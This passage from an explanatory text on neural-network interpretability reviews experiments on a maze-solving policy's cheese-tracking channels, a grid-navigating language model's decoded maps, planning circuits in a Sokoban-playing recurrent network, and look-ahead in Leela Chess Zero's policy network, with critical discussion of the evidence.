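
The control channels show no sign of depending on the cheese, as expected. But for the cheese channels, the change with the cheese in the same place is 70 per cent as large as with the cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues reasonably point out that this average doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones, and that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. The branching points are the better place to look for an effect of the cheese,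 but the 11 per cent result still stands.

In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest route there. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures indicate that the edits influenced the mouse's route but did not reliably control it. With a probability of 0.647 for each correct move, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time. The averages also include squares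 on the way to the top-right corner, where the unedited network tends to go anyway.

The edits were less effective the further the target was from the route between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner, but they still made the mouse more likely to reach distant squares. In an online discussion of the work, a team member roughly guessed that an edit would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

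These failures don't necessarily count against the idea that the channels represent cheese. Real cheese often fails to attract the mouse when it is far from the corner, so an edit that has the same effect as distant cheese should often fail too. But real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore also get information about the cheese from outside the eleven channels.

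### Belief or motive

When Mini and colleagues first described this work in a blog post, they presented channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why it wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese was. Channel 55 does change when the cheese is moved, as a belief about the cheese's location should.

The first of the team's two replies was that several channels track the cheese but seem to drive the mouse towards it under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for instance, affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore be a gate that lets the sight of cheese trigger one particular kind of pursuit.

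The second reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese. Any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motives, and on this view a channel that supplies the target is one of them. The reader accepted this but still wanted to separate beliefs from values, because changing a belief in an agent that made complicated plans would have effects that were hard to foresee, and changing its values might redirect it more dependably.

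Another experiment by the team gives some support to the belief reading. They ran the network at the mouse's starting square with and without cheese, and called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. At the starting square this is trivial, because the subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese, but there was no guarantee that it would work at other squares. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent.

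In several mazes, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture. The vector also worked in other mazes, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not change how often the mouse went for the cheese. If the vector carried the information that there is cheese at a certain place, adding it would give the network no new information, whereas if it carried a desire for cheese, one might expect adding it to make the mouse go for the cheese more often. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects, so subtracting the vector does more than hide the cheese.

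The edits to channel 55 can't settle whether the mouse believes that there is cheese on square X or has an urge to go to X, because it should go to X in either case. Separating the two readings requires a situation in which a mouse that knows where the cheese is should do something other than approach it.

A researcher could create such a situation by training a new policy in mazes where the cheese is sometimes rewarding and sometimes harmful, with a coloured border to show which. Once the policy reliably seeks good cheese and avoids bad cheese, the researcher could edit a cheese-tracking channel to mark square X under each colour. If the channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is, the mouse should go to X when the border means "good" and avoid it when the border means "bad". If the channel encodes a pull towards a place, the mouse should go to X in both cases. The network might also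 encode both, with location in earlier layers and attraction in later ones.

The original network might still have a single state that serves as both belief and motive. It never met a situation where knowing the cheese's location was useful for anything except going there, so training did not favour separating the two. A partial test is possible without retraining, because the network, like the CoinRun agents, has a critic that estimates future reward. If editing channel 55 to put "cheese" next to the mouse raised this estimate as real cheese does, the channel would be supplying information for more than one purpose, as a belief should.

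Another reader suggested repeating the cheese subtraction at every layer. At the input, the subtraction erases the cheese from the picture. The layer where it stops working might be where the network has finished interpreting the picture and begun choosing a route. The experiment would be useful, but the subtraction could also fail in later layers because the activations there depend more on where the mouse is.

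### Judging an agent by its own map

Arghal and colleagues used the maps they decoded from their language model, which navigates a grid, to check whether its mistakes made sense given its beliefs. The model is not a small policy, but its task is close to the mouse's, and it also received a full description of the grid.

To decode the maps, the researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning, and trained a probe to predict what was on each square. A small neural-network probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls. On grids of 11 × 11 squares it scored 75.7 per cent, while a linear probe on the same activations scored 39.1 per cent. The decoded map therefore depends heavily on the choice of probe, and it is hard to tell whether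 an error on the map comes from the model or the probe.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that many of these failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

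This is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is weak. About 87 per cent of the agent's moves fitted the real grid, and fewer fitted the decoded map. If the map captured what the agent believed, it should predict the agent's moves at least as well as the real grid does. The researchers think the map did worse because they reduced a blurred map to a single best guess for each position. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the fit rose above that of the real grid. However, adding candidates also makes it easier for any move to fit one of them.

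The 57.9 per cent figure also needs a baseline. On open floor, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would look right even on an unrelated map. Maps decoded from other runs would provide that baseline. The figure was lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in the most maze-like grids, where there is only one route and a chance match is less likely.

The researchers also tried activation patching, using grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map, had no effect on the model's moves. Patching changed the moves only when it covered every layer, and only at the description of the grid or immediately before the answer. The model may store so many copies of the map that changing one makes no difference, or it may compute its moves from the description without using the map that the probes recovered.

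## Planning in a Sokoban-playing network

The language model's moves did not change when researchers edited the activations where probes had found its map. Experiments on networks that play Sokoban have given clearer results. Researchers have decoded what looks like a plan from a network's activations, altered it and watched the network carry out the altered version. They have also traced how one such network builds its plans in its weights.

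In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. The order in which the player places the boxes also matters, because a box on its target may block the way for another. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and 8 × 8 squares inside an outer wall.

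### Time before the first move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its three recurrent layers run in sequence three times per move, and each round is called a tick. The last layer's output feeds back into the first. Each layer updates a square's values based mainly on the current values of that square and its eight neighbours, weighted by a small grid of numbers called a kernel. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The design has no built-in procedure for listing possible moves, simulating them or comparing the results.

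Guez and colleagues preferred to define planning by its effects rather than by an agent's inner workings. In their view, a planner should handle unfamiliar layouts, learn from a modest number of examples and perform better when given more time to compute. They asked whether we should deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Block's conversation machine is a reason to be cautious about this definition, since it also produces the right behaviour.

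The network did very well by the first of these standards. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of the test levels, none of which it had trained on. A large convolutional network without recurrence solved 96 per cent. Three networks with a built-in planning procedure, such as a search tree or a simulation of future moves, solved between 56 and 84 per cent.

Researchers give the network more time by showing it the opening position for several steps and ignoring the moves it chooses, so that only its activations change. In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, though the rate declined slightly with more than 16. Levels with long solutions benefited most. In levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the network tended to push that box onto a target about four steps too early, and six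 thinking steps prevented the mistake.

Early in a level, the network also often takes extra time by walking in a circle back to its starting position. A two-step circle loses 0.2 points. Ignoring discounting and the points for individual boxes, it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of earning the 10 points for finishing by more than two percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained the network with the option of standing still at a smaller penalty than moving. It spent as many steps on these delays as before, but stood still for more of them. The network therefore seems to benefit from the delay rather than from the walking itself.

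None of this shows how the network uses the time. Information mostly travels one square per layer update, so a network might need several moves to relate a box to a distant wall, whether or not it has a plan.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these plans when it acts. They drop the usual requirement that the agent have an explicit world model.

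Bush and colleagues studied one trained copy of the network, and Taufeeque and colleagues studied another copy of the same design. The first receives an 8 × 8 board with seven numbers for each square and was trained for 250 million steps. The second receives a 10 × 10 image that includes the outer wall, with one coloured pixel per square, and was trained for 2 billion steps. Agreement between the copies suggests that a finding doesn't depend on one lucky training run, but a figure measured on one copy may not hold for the other.

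Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer can also be "never". The correct answers depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label an episode's steps only after it had finished. A probe's only input is the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square in question. With 32 weights for each of five answers, it has 160 parameters, too few to do much route-finding of its own.

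Most squares are "never" squares, and a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored each answer separately by its F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of squares given an answer that deserved it, and R is the share of squares deserving the answer that received it. They then averaged over the five answers. A probe that always says "never" has an F1 of 0 for each of the four directions, so its average is at most 0.2.

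Probes on the network's activations scored far higher than probes on the picture of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input greatly improved its score on the picture but hardly changed it on the activations, which suggests that the network stores each step of a route at the square where it will happen. In the other copy, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

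When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The box routes had far fewer mistakes than the agent routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first plans the boxes' moves and then plans the agent's moves to fit them.

To test whether the plans improve with time, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. The probes' scores rose over that time. The scores measure agreement with what the agent later did, so the rise shows only that the network was settling on a course of action, possibly a bad one. But the network also solves more levels when given extra time, so the plans it settles on must on the whole be better.

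The evidence for evaluation, the second condition, consists of examples. In one level, the arrows first showed a box taking the shortest route to a target, down a corridor. Pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows first showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. By the fifth tick, the arrows showed the other box going to a different target.

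These examples are suggestive, but the researchers designed the levels to make the plans easy to see and chose which episodes to show. We also can't tell from a replaced route why the network replaced it. The network might have predicted the blockage, or it might have learned that arrows in narrow corridors tend to cause problems.

### Making the agent take the long way

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent can solve by either a short route or a long one. In half of them, the agent has to walk to a part of the board that contains all the boxes and targets. In the others, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent has to push the fourth along one of two routes. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

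The researchers then edited the activations by adding the probe's weights to them. They added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction leading along the long route on that route's first square. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random numbers of similar size. The table gives the average success rates over five trained or random probes, with 200 levels of each type.

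| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits work surprisingly often, though their success rate varies widely between random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Part of each edit disturbs the squares of the short route at every step, and in a level with only two routes, that may be enough to send the agent down the other one. The box edits in layer 1 are therefore weak evidence, since their success rate is 25 points above a noisy baseline. In layer 3 the gap is 77 points, which disruption alone can't explain.

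The plans after the edits are more informative than the success rates. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route with a direction. In the examples they show, the plan's arrows ran along the rest of the route a few steps later, so the network had filled in squares that nobody edited.

Taufeeque and colleagues object that these levels are too simple to need long plans. On standard hard levels, adding a probe's weights was not enough to produce an effect. They instead made the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's output p·h to a chosen value α:

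h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|².

With this method, edits to the box plan changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obviously hopeless position, so their failure hints that the network evaluates pushes. Once the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

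Edits to the agent's route succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the more generous count, whereas Bush and colleagues had succeeded over 90 per cent of the time. Differences between the levels probably explain much of the gap. The special levels require a long walk without any pushing, so the plan for the agent matters most there. In ordinary levels, the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent has to go.

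Bush and colleagues also saved their network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each saved version, they measured how well probes could decode its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve after five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the network reliably benefited from extra time only once probes could decode its plans. Many abilities improve at once during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits. The link may also be specific to early training. In the other copy, the gain from thinking time appeared within 70 million steps, then kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve most medium levels without extra time.

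### How the network stores a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of the copy trained for 2 billion steps to find out what produces the arrows. That copy's three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers could label 75 of them.

Fifty-nine of the network's channels are path channels. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Twenty of the path channels each represent a single direction for boxes, 10 each represent a single direction for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Each square stores only the move made from it, so a long route needs no more memory per square than a short one.

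This arrangement would fail if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by using separate short-term and long-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps and the 40 after that. The arrow for the second box stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves into a short-term one.

When the researchers edited the box channels directly, the network took the different action they had chosen in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more often than when they used the probes. Editing the agent channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, well above the 20.7 per cent with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues say the remaining gap exists because the agent channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

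### One box and one obstacle

Consider a small board with a box (B), a target (T) and a wall (#) with a dead-end pocket facing the box:

```
. . . . . .
. . . . . .
. . # # . .
. B . # T .
. . # # . .
```

The direct route to the right ends in the pocket, so the box has to go up, across and down. With the mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network would find this route as follows.

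The kernels that process the input image start several short segments at once. They raise the values for "up" on the squares above the box and for "right" on the squares beside it. From the target they work backwards, raising the values for "down" on the squares above it, because a box moving down through those squares would reach it.

Other kernels then extend the segments. If "up" has a high value on one square, a forward kernel raises "up" on the square above. A backward kernel works back from a target, raising "down" on squares further and further above it. Turning kernels pass the value to a different direction, so "up" on one square can raise "right" on the square the box would reach. Because turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight kernels, routes tend to continue straight until something stops them. In the example, the segment from the box grows upwards and branches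 to the right, the segment from the target grows backwards and branches to the left, and the two meet in the second row.

Meanwhile, the segment that goes right from the box has reached the end of the pocket. Walls, targets and other boxes contribute negative values that stop a segment from growing through them. The kernels that spread positive values along a route also spread negative ones, which is how the network abandons a dead end. Here, a negative value at the wall lowers the value for "right" in the pocket and then on the box's own square.

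The box's square now has an arrow pointing up and a weakening arrow pointing right. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, and each reinforces itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "up" is at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that every update adds half of a direction's own value and subtracts half of its rival's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The lead doubles each time, and one more update takes "right" below zero. The surviving arrows form a route of seven pushes:

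```
. . . . . .
. → → → ↓ .
. ↑ # # ↓ .
. ↑ . # T .
. . # # . .
```

To push the box up, the agent has to stand below it, so the agent channels copy the box's route shifted by one square. Their own extension kernels find a path for the agent to reach the box. Four other channels pick out the next move at the agent's position, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the network's final layers read it.

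Taufeeque and colleagues tested how routes compete in a level where going down then right was as good as going right then down. Both routes were visible in the activations from the start. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" in this network, and it had won on the box's square by the end of the second step. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

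The researchers tested the pruning by making negative values on a route positive. This stopped the neighbouring square from losing its value in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, including competition between routes and avoidance of hopeless positions.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, all also had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most of the networks showed clear competition between directions. In the main network, the competition had appeared after 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

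### What makes one route better than another

A conventional search program simulates the whole board after each possible move, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best one. In the Sokoban network, a path channel's value indicates both that a step belongs to a route and how strongly the network favours it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these values to a search program's scores, and they compare the extension kernels to the program's model of how moves change the board.

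In an earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no separate measure of how good a plan was, and the benefit of thinking time didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search program, had to examine in a level. If the network stores a route's value in the same numbers as the route itself, their failure to find a separate measure is less surprising.

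Although the training reward favours shorter solutions, the values mainly reflected how soon and how strongly a route connected to the target, rather than its length. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter.

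In ordinary play this hardly matters. Routes grow about one square at a time, so the shortest one normally connects first, and a preference for early connections produces the same behaviour as a preference for short routes. The CoinRun agents also learned to pursue something that accompanied the intended goal in training, although here the substitution is harmless. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search, and they point to this gap between its values and its reward.

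So the network meets Bush and colleagues' second condition, but only in a narrow sense. It works out where successive pushes would take a box and drops routes that run into obstacles, and the remaining routes compete. It treats each box separately, so it doesn't appear to represent how the whole board would look afterwards. The kernels explain how the network drops a route that hits a wall. They explain less well how it detects that a box in a corridor would shut the agent out, which depends on where the agent could still walk.

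Standard search algorithms consist of simple local steps, and some extend paths outwards from the start and the goal until they meet. If those algorithms plan, the simplicity of this network's steps is no reason to deny that it plans, even though values spreading from square to square may seem no more like planning than water finding its way through a maze.

### Removing the plan from memory

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, wiping their memory should do more damage than wiping the memory of the other 37 channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each group's activations with those the network would have produced from the previous picture alone, starting with no memory. This removes anything the channels had built up over several steps but still lets them respond to the board.

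Intervening on the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. To account for the difference in group size, a further test intervened on random selections of 37 path channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent, still about four times the drop for the other channels.

Even without any memory in its path channels, the network keeps over two fifths of its original solve rate. It still runs nine layer updates before each move, which is probably enough to work out a short route from scratch each time. The 10.5 per cent is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that some information that matters over several steps lies outside the best-understood channels.

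In a different experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues used the explanation to repair a failure. The network had trained only on boards of one size, and its final layers accept only that size. The researchers replaced those layers with a simple probe of 135 parameters that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer, which let the network play on boards two to three times as large in area. It solved a level of 13 × 17 squares, but failed on a simple zigzag level once the board was larger than 15 × 15.

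This happens because the activations along a route fade as it grows, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain these activations by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25. In another type of level, the limit rose from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in loops and became chaotic. Because the fix follows from the proposed mechanism, its success is good evidence for it, at least for long routes.

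### What remains unexplained

The account is incomplete. Nobody has found a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, although their activations sometimes matter and the network seems to use them more on difficult levels. The account also doesn't explain why the network tends to extend routes towards boxes and targets when these are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The extension rules alone would spread routes in every open direction.

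The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and then goes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how it decides when to switch. This is a large gap, because ordering the boxes is much of what makes Sokoban difficult. In some levels, a change that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square, leads the network to choose a different plan that isn't necessarily better.

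Bush and colleagues also found that when they removed the agent from the board, the network still represented routes from boxes to targets, even though nothing could push the boxes. In some of these levels, the routes later disappeared entirely.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, and preliminary evidence of it in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But the detailed reverse engineering covers only one network design and one game, and the design suits the game unusually well because every layer has a position for each square of the board.

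### Does the network understand Sokoban?

The network does better on the five tests than the maze solver. A small probe can read information about future pushes from its activations, and editing those activations redirects the agent. But the network sometimes represents a blocked route as open, and when it has too little time, it may act on an unfinished plan and make the level unsolvable.

The network's planning generalizes in some ways but not others. Bush and colleagues showed that it forms sensible plans with five or six boxes and revises them when a wall appears on the planned route or an existing wall disappears. But its routes fade out on large boards. A person who could solve a small zigzag would have no trouble with a longer one, so this failure shows that the network has the rule for extending a route only within a limited range.

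The network passes the test of unification more convincingly. It uses the same few kernels to extend routes on every square, rather than separate answers for trillions of arrangements of boxes, targets and player. This is partly because its designers made it apply the same weights everywhere, but what those weights do came from training. Training produced the rules that a box keeps moving in the direction of the push, that a wall stops it and that a route to a target can grow backwards.

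These rules also give the Sokoban network a model of what a move does, which policy B lacked in the corridor. The network's kernels reflect what a push does to a box, and it uses them to connect pushes it has not yet made. If understanding requires some grasp of the effects of actions, this is a reason to credit the network with a little understanding of how boxes move.

The algorithm works only on a grid where boxes move in this way, which may still make us hesitate to say that the network understands the game. This objection isn't decisive, since a person can understand chess without being able to play bridge. But understanding a subject usually includes some ability to cope when part of it changes. The tests so far have changed the layout of the board, the number of boxes and the size of the grid, but not the rules of pushing.

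If the player could also pull boxes, it could free a box from a corner whenever it could get next to the box and step away. Someone who understands Sokoban could work this out after hearing the new rule, but the network has no input for a rule. What it has learned about pushing is in its weights, so it would keep avoiding corners until further training changed them.

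## Look-ahead in a chess network and how it is overridden

The Sokoban network can improve a plan over several moves because it carries activations forward from one move to the next. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero has to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, which turns the position into a probability for every legal move. Jenner and colleagues report that the network is rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, even without the search program that normally runs with it.

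Human players find many strong moves by looking ahead. A sacrifice, for example, gives up a piece immediately and brings an advantage only after the opponent has replied, so it usually looks bad to someone who considers only the current board. A large network might instead have learned what winning sacrifices tend to look like, just as a player can spot a knight fork from its shape without calculating. The network learned to predict which moves a search through hundreds of positions would prefer, and training would have favoured either method of doing so.

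### Traces of the third move

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that pattern recognition alone was unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They kept those whose line was at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and every puzzle that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 puzzles were left.

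In one of these positions, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's. Leela has separate activations for each square, so the researchers guessed that it would store information about the rook's move on h4.

They tested the guess with activation patching. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to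 13. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the changed square or the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average (50 per cent to 37).

In the last few layers, the square where the first move lands matters most, so the information has to get there from the third move's square. Leela is a transformer, in which components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information passes from one square to the other. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight linking the third move's square to the first move's square is often large. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095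 weights to zero had much less effect.

Other heads mainly link squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet, which is closer to evaluating a future move than storing it.

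The researchers also trained a probe to find the square of the third move, given the square of the first. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

### Later moves and alternative lines

These experiments followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network.

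The results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When the opponent replies on a different square, patching any single head has little effect. The fifth move's square also matters a lot in some patterns of play and hardly at all in others. This looks more like a set of mechanisms for common tactics than one general procedure. But the third, fifth and seventh moves are important in similar patterns, so Cruz suggests that the network reuses the same mechanisms at different distances.

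Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. A network that considers both lines would be expected to switch this way, but so could one that had separately learned a response to each tactical opportunity.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether look-ahead determines the move that Leela makes. They read a provisional move from every layer using the policy head, the part of the network that turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. To read layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head. This method extends the logit lens and trains no new parameters, so it can't learn any chess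 of its own, as a probe might.

The researchers played these readouts against one another in a tournament. The rating rose from 351 before the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. These ratings aren't comparable with the Lichess figure. The readouts are therefore meaningful, but the layers don't gradually refine one decision, since a middle layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking.

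A forgotten puzzle is one in which the correct first move ranks top at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using much the same selection criteria as the earlier study, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network moves the queen to c8.

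| Readout (layers numbered from 0) | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning move already ranks first at layer 0, but look-ahead is very unlikely to be the reason. Four queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability at that layer, and the top-ranked one happens to be correct. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier readout gives the right move, so there are many chances for a crude preference to produce it. The "forgotten" label alone therefore doesn't show that the network worked out the answer.

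### Whether look-ahead still works

For that reason, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles tested. In the example, setting the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 to zero reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead was still supporting the move, but too weakly for the network to choose it.

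In puzzles the network failed to solve, a probe found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. However, the researchers had to give the probe the correct first move, since the network hadn't chosen it. The result shows that the network encodes how the winning line continues, but not that it recognises the line as winning.

The most direct test used the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked top at layer 13. The researchers cut the link from the third move's square to the first move's square in head 12 of layer 12, and a similar link in layer 13 that partly backs it up. The correct move lost its top rank in 32.2 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 8.4 per cent when they cut other heavily weighted links. These links were therefore needed to keep the right move on top in about 1,200 puzzles, or 14 per cent of all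 the forgotten ones. The share that depended on look-ahead is probably higher, because information can also travel by other routes. Even so, there is much broader evidence that look-ahead is present than that it produced the forgotten answer.

### The value head

The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by making each move on the board and giving the network the new position. This tests whether the network can recognise a good position once it gets there, so the result does not prove that it knew the correct move was better when it chose.

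Before the correct move is played, the value head gives the forgotten puzzles an average win probability of 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. After the correct move, its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6 per cent. The rise is larger in the queen example, from 1.4 per cent before the winning move to 99.8 per cent after it.

Sandmann and colleagues also averaged the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability for that move. The result was a 23.0 per cent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. The two outputs therefore agree at the puzzle position, where the policy head gives the winning move a low probability and the value head estimates a low chance of winning.

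### A learned preference for safe play

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so much of the override happens in the final step, which processes each square separately. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chooses a quiet move instead of the correct one.

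To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, which score features of a position such as the safety of the king. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m and the sum covers all legal moves. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

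The researchers then steered the network away from this preference. They calculated which change to the layer 13 activations would most increase its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction, by the same amount on all 64 squares in every position. The network's score on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes helped much less. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection.

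This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but it doesn't mean the network had already worked out 71.7 per cent of the answers. The same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Nearly all the forgotten puzzles (98.3 per cent) begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general shift towards such moves would solve some of them without any look-ahead. The researchers checked for this and found that it explained only part of the effect.

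They also tested whether training had taught the network to play these positions safely. They ran the search that generates the training targets on each forgotten puzzle, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of the weight. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. The preference for safety more likely came from ordinary positions, where the safe move is usually correct, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right because the coin was always there.

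### How typical the puzzles are

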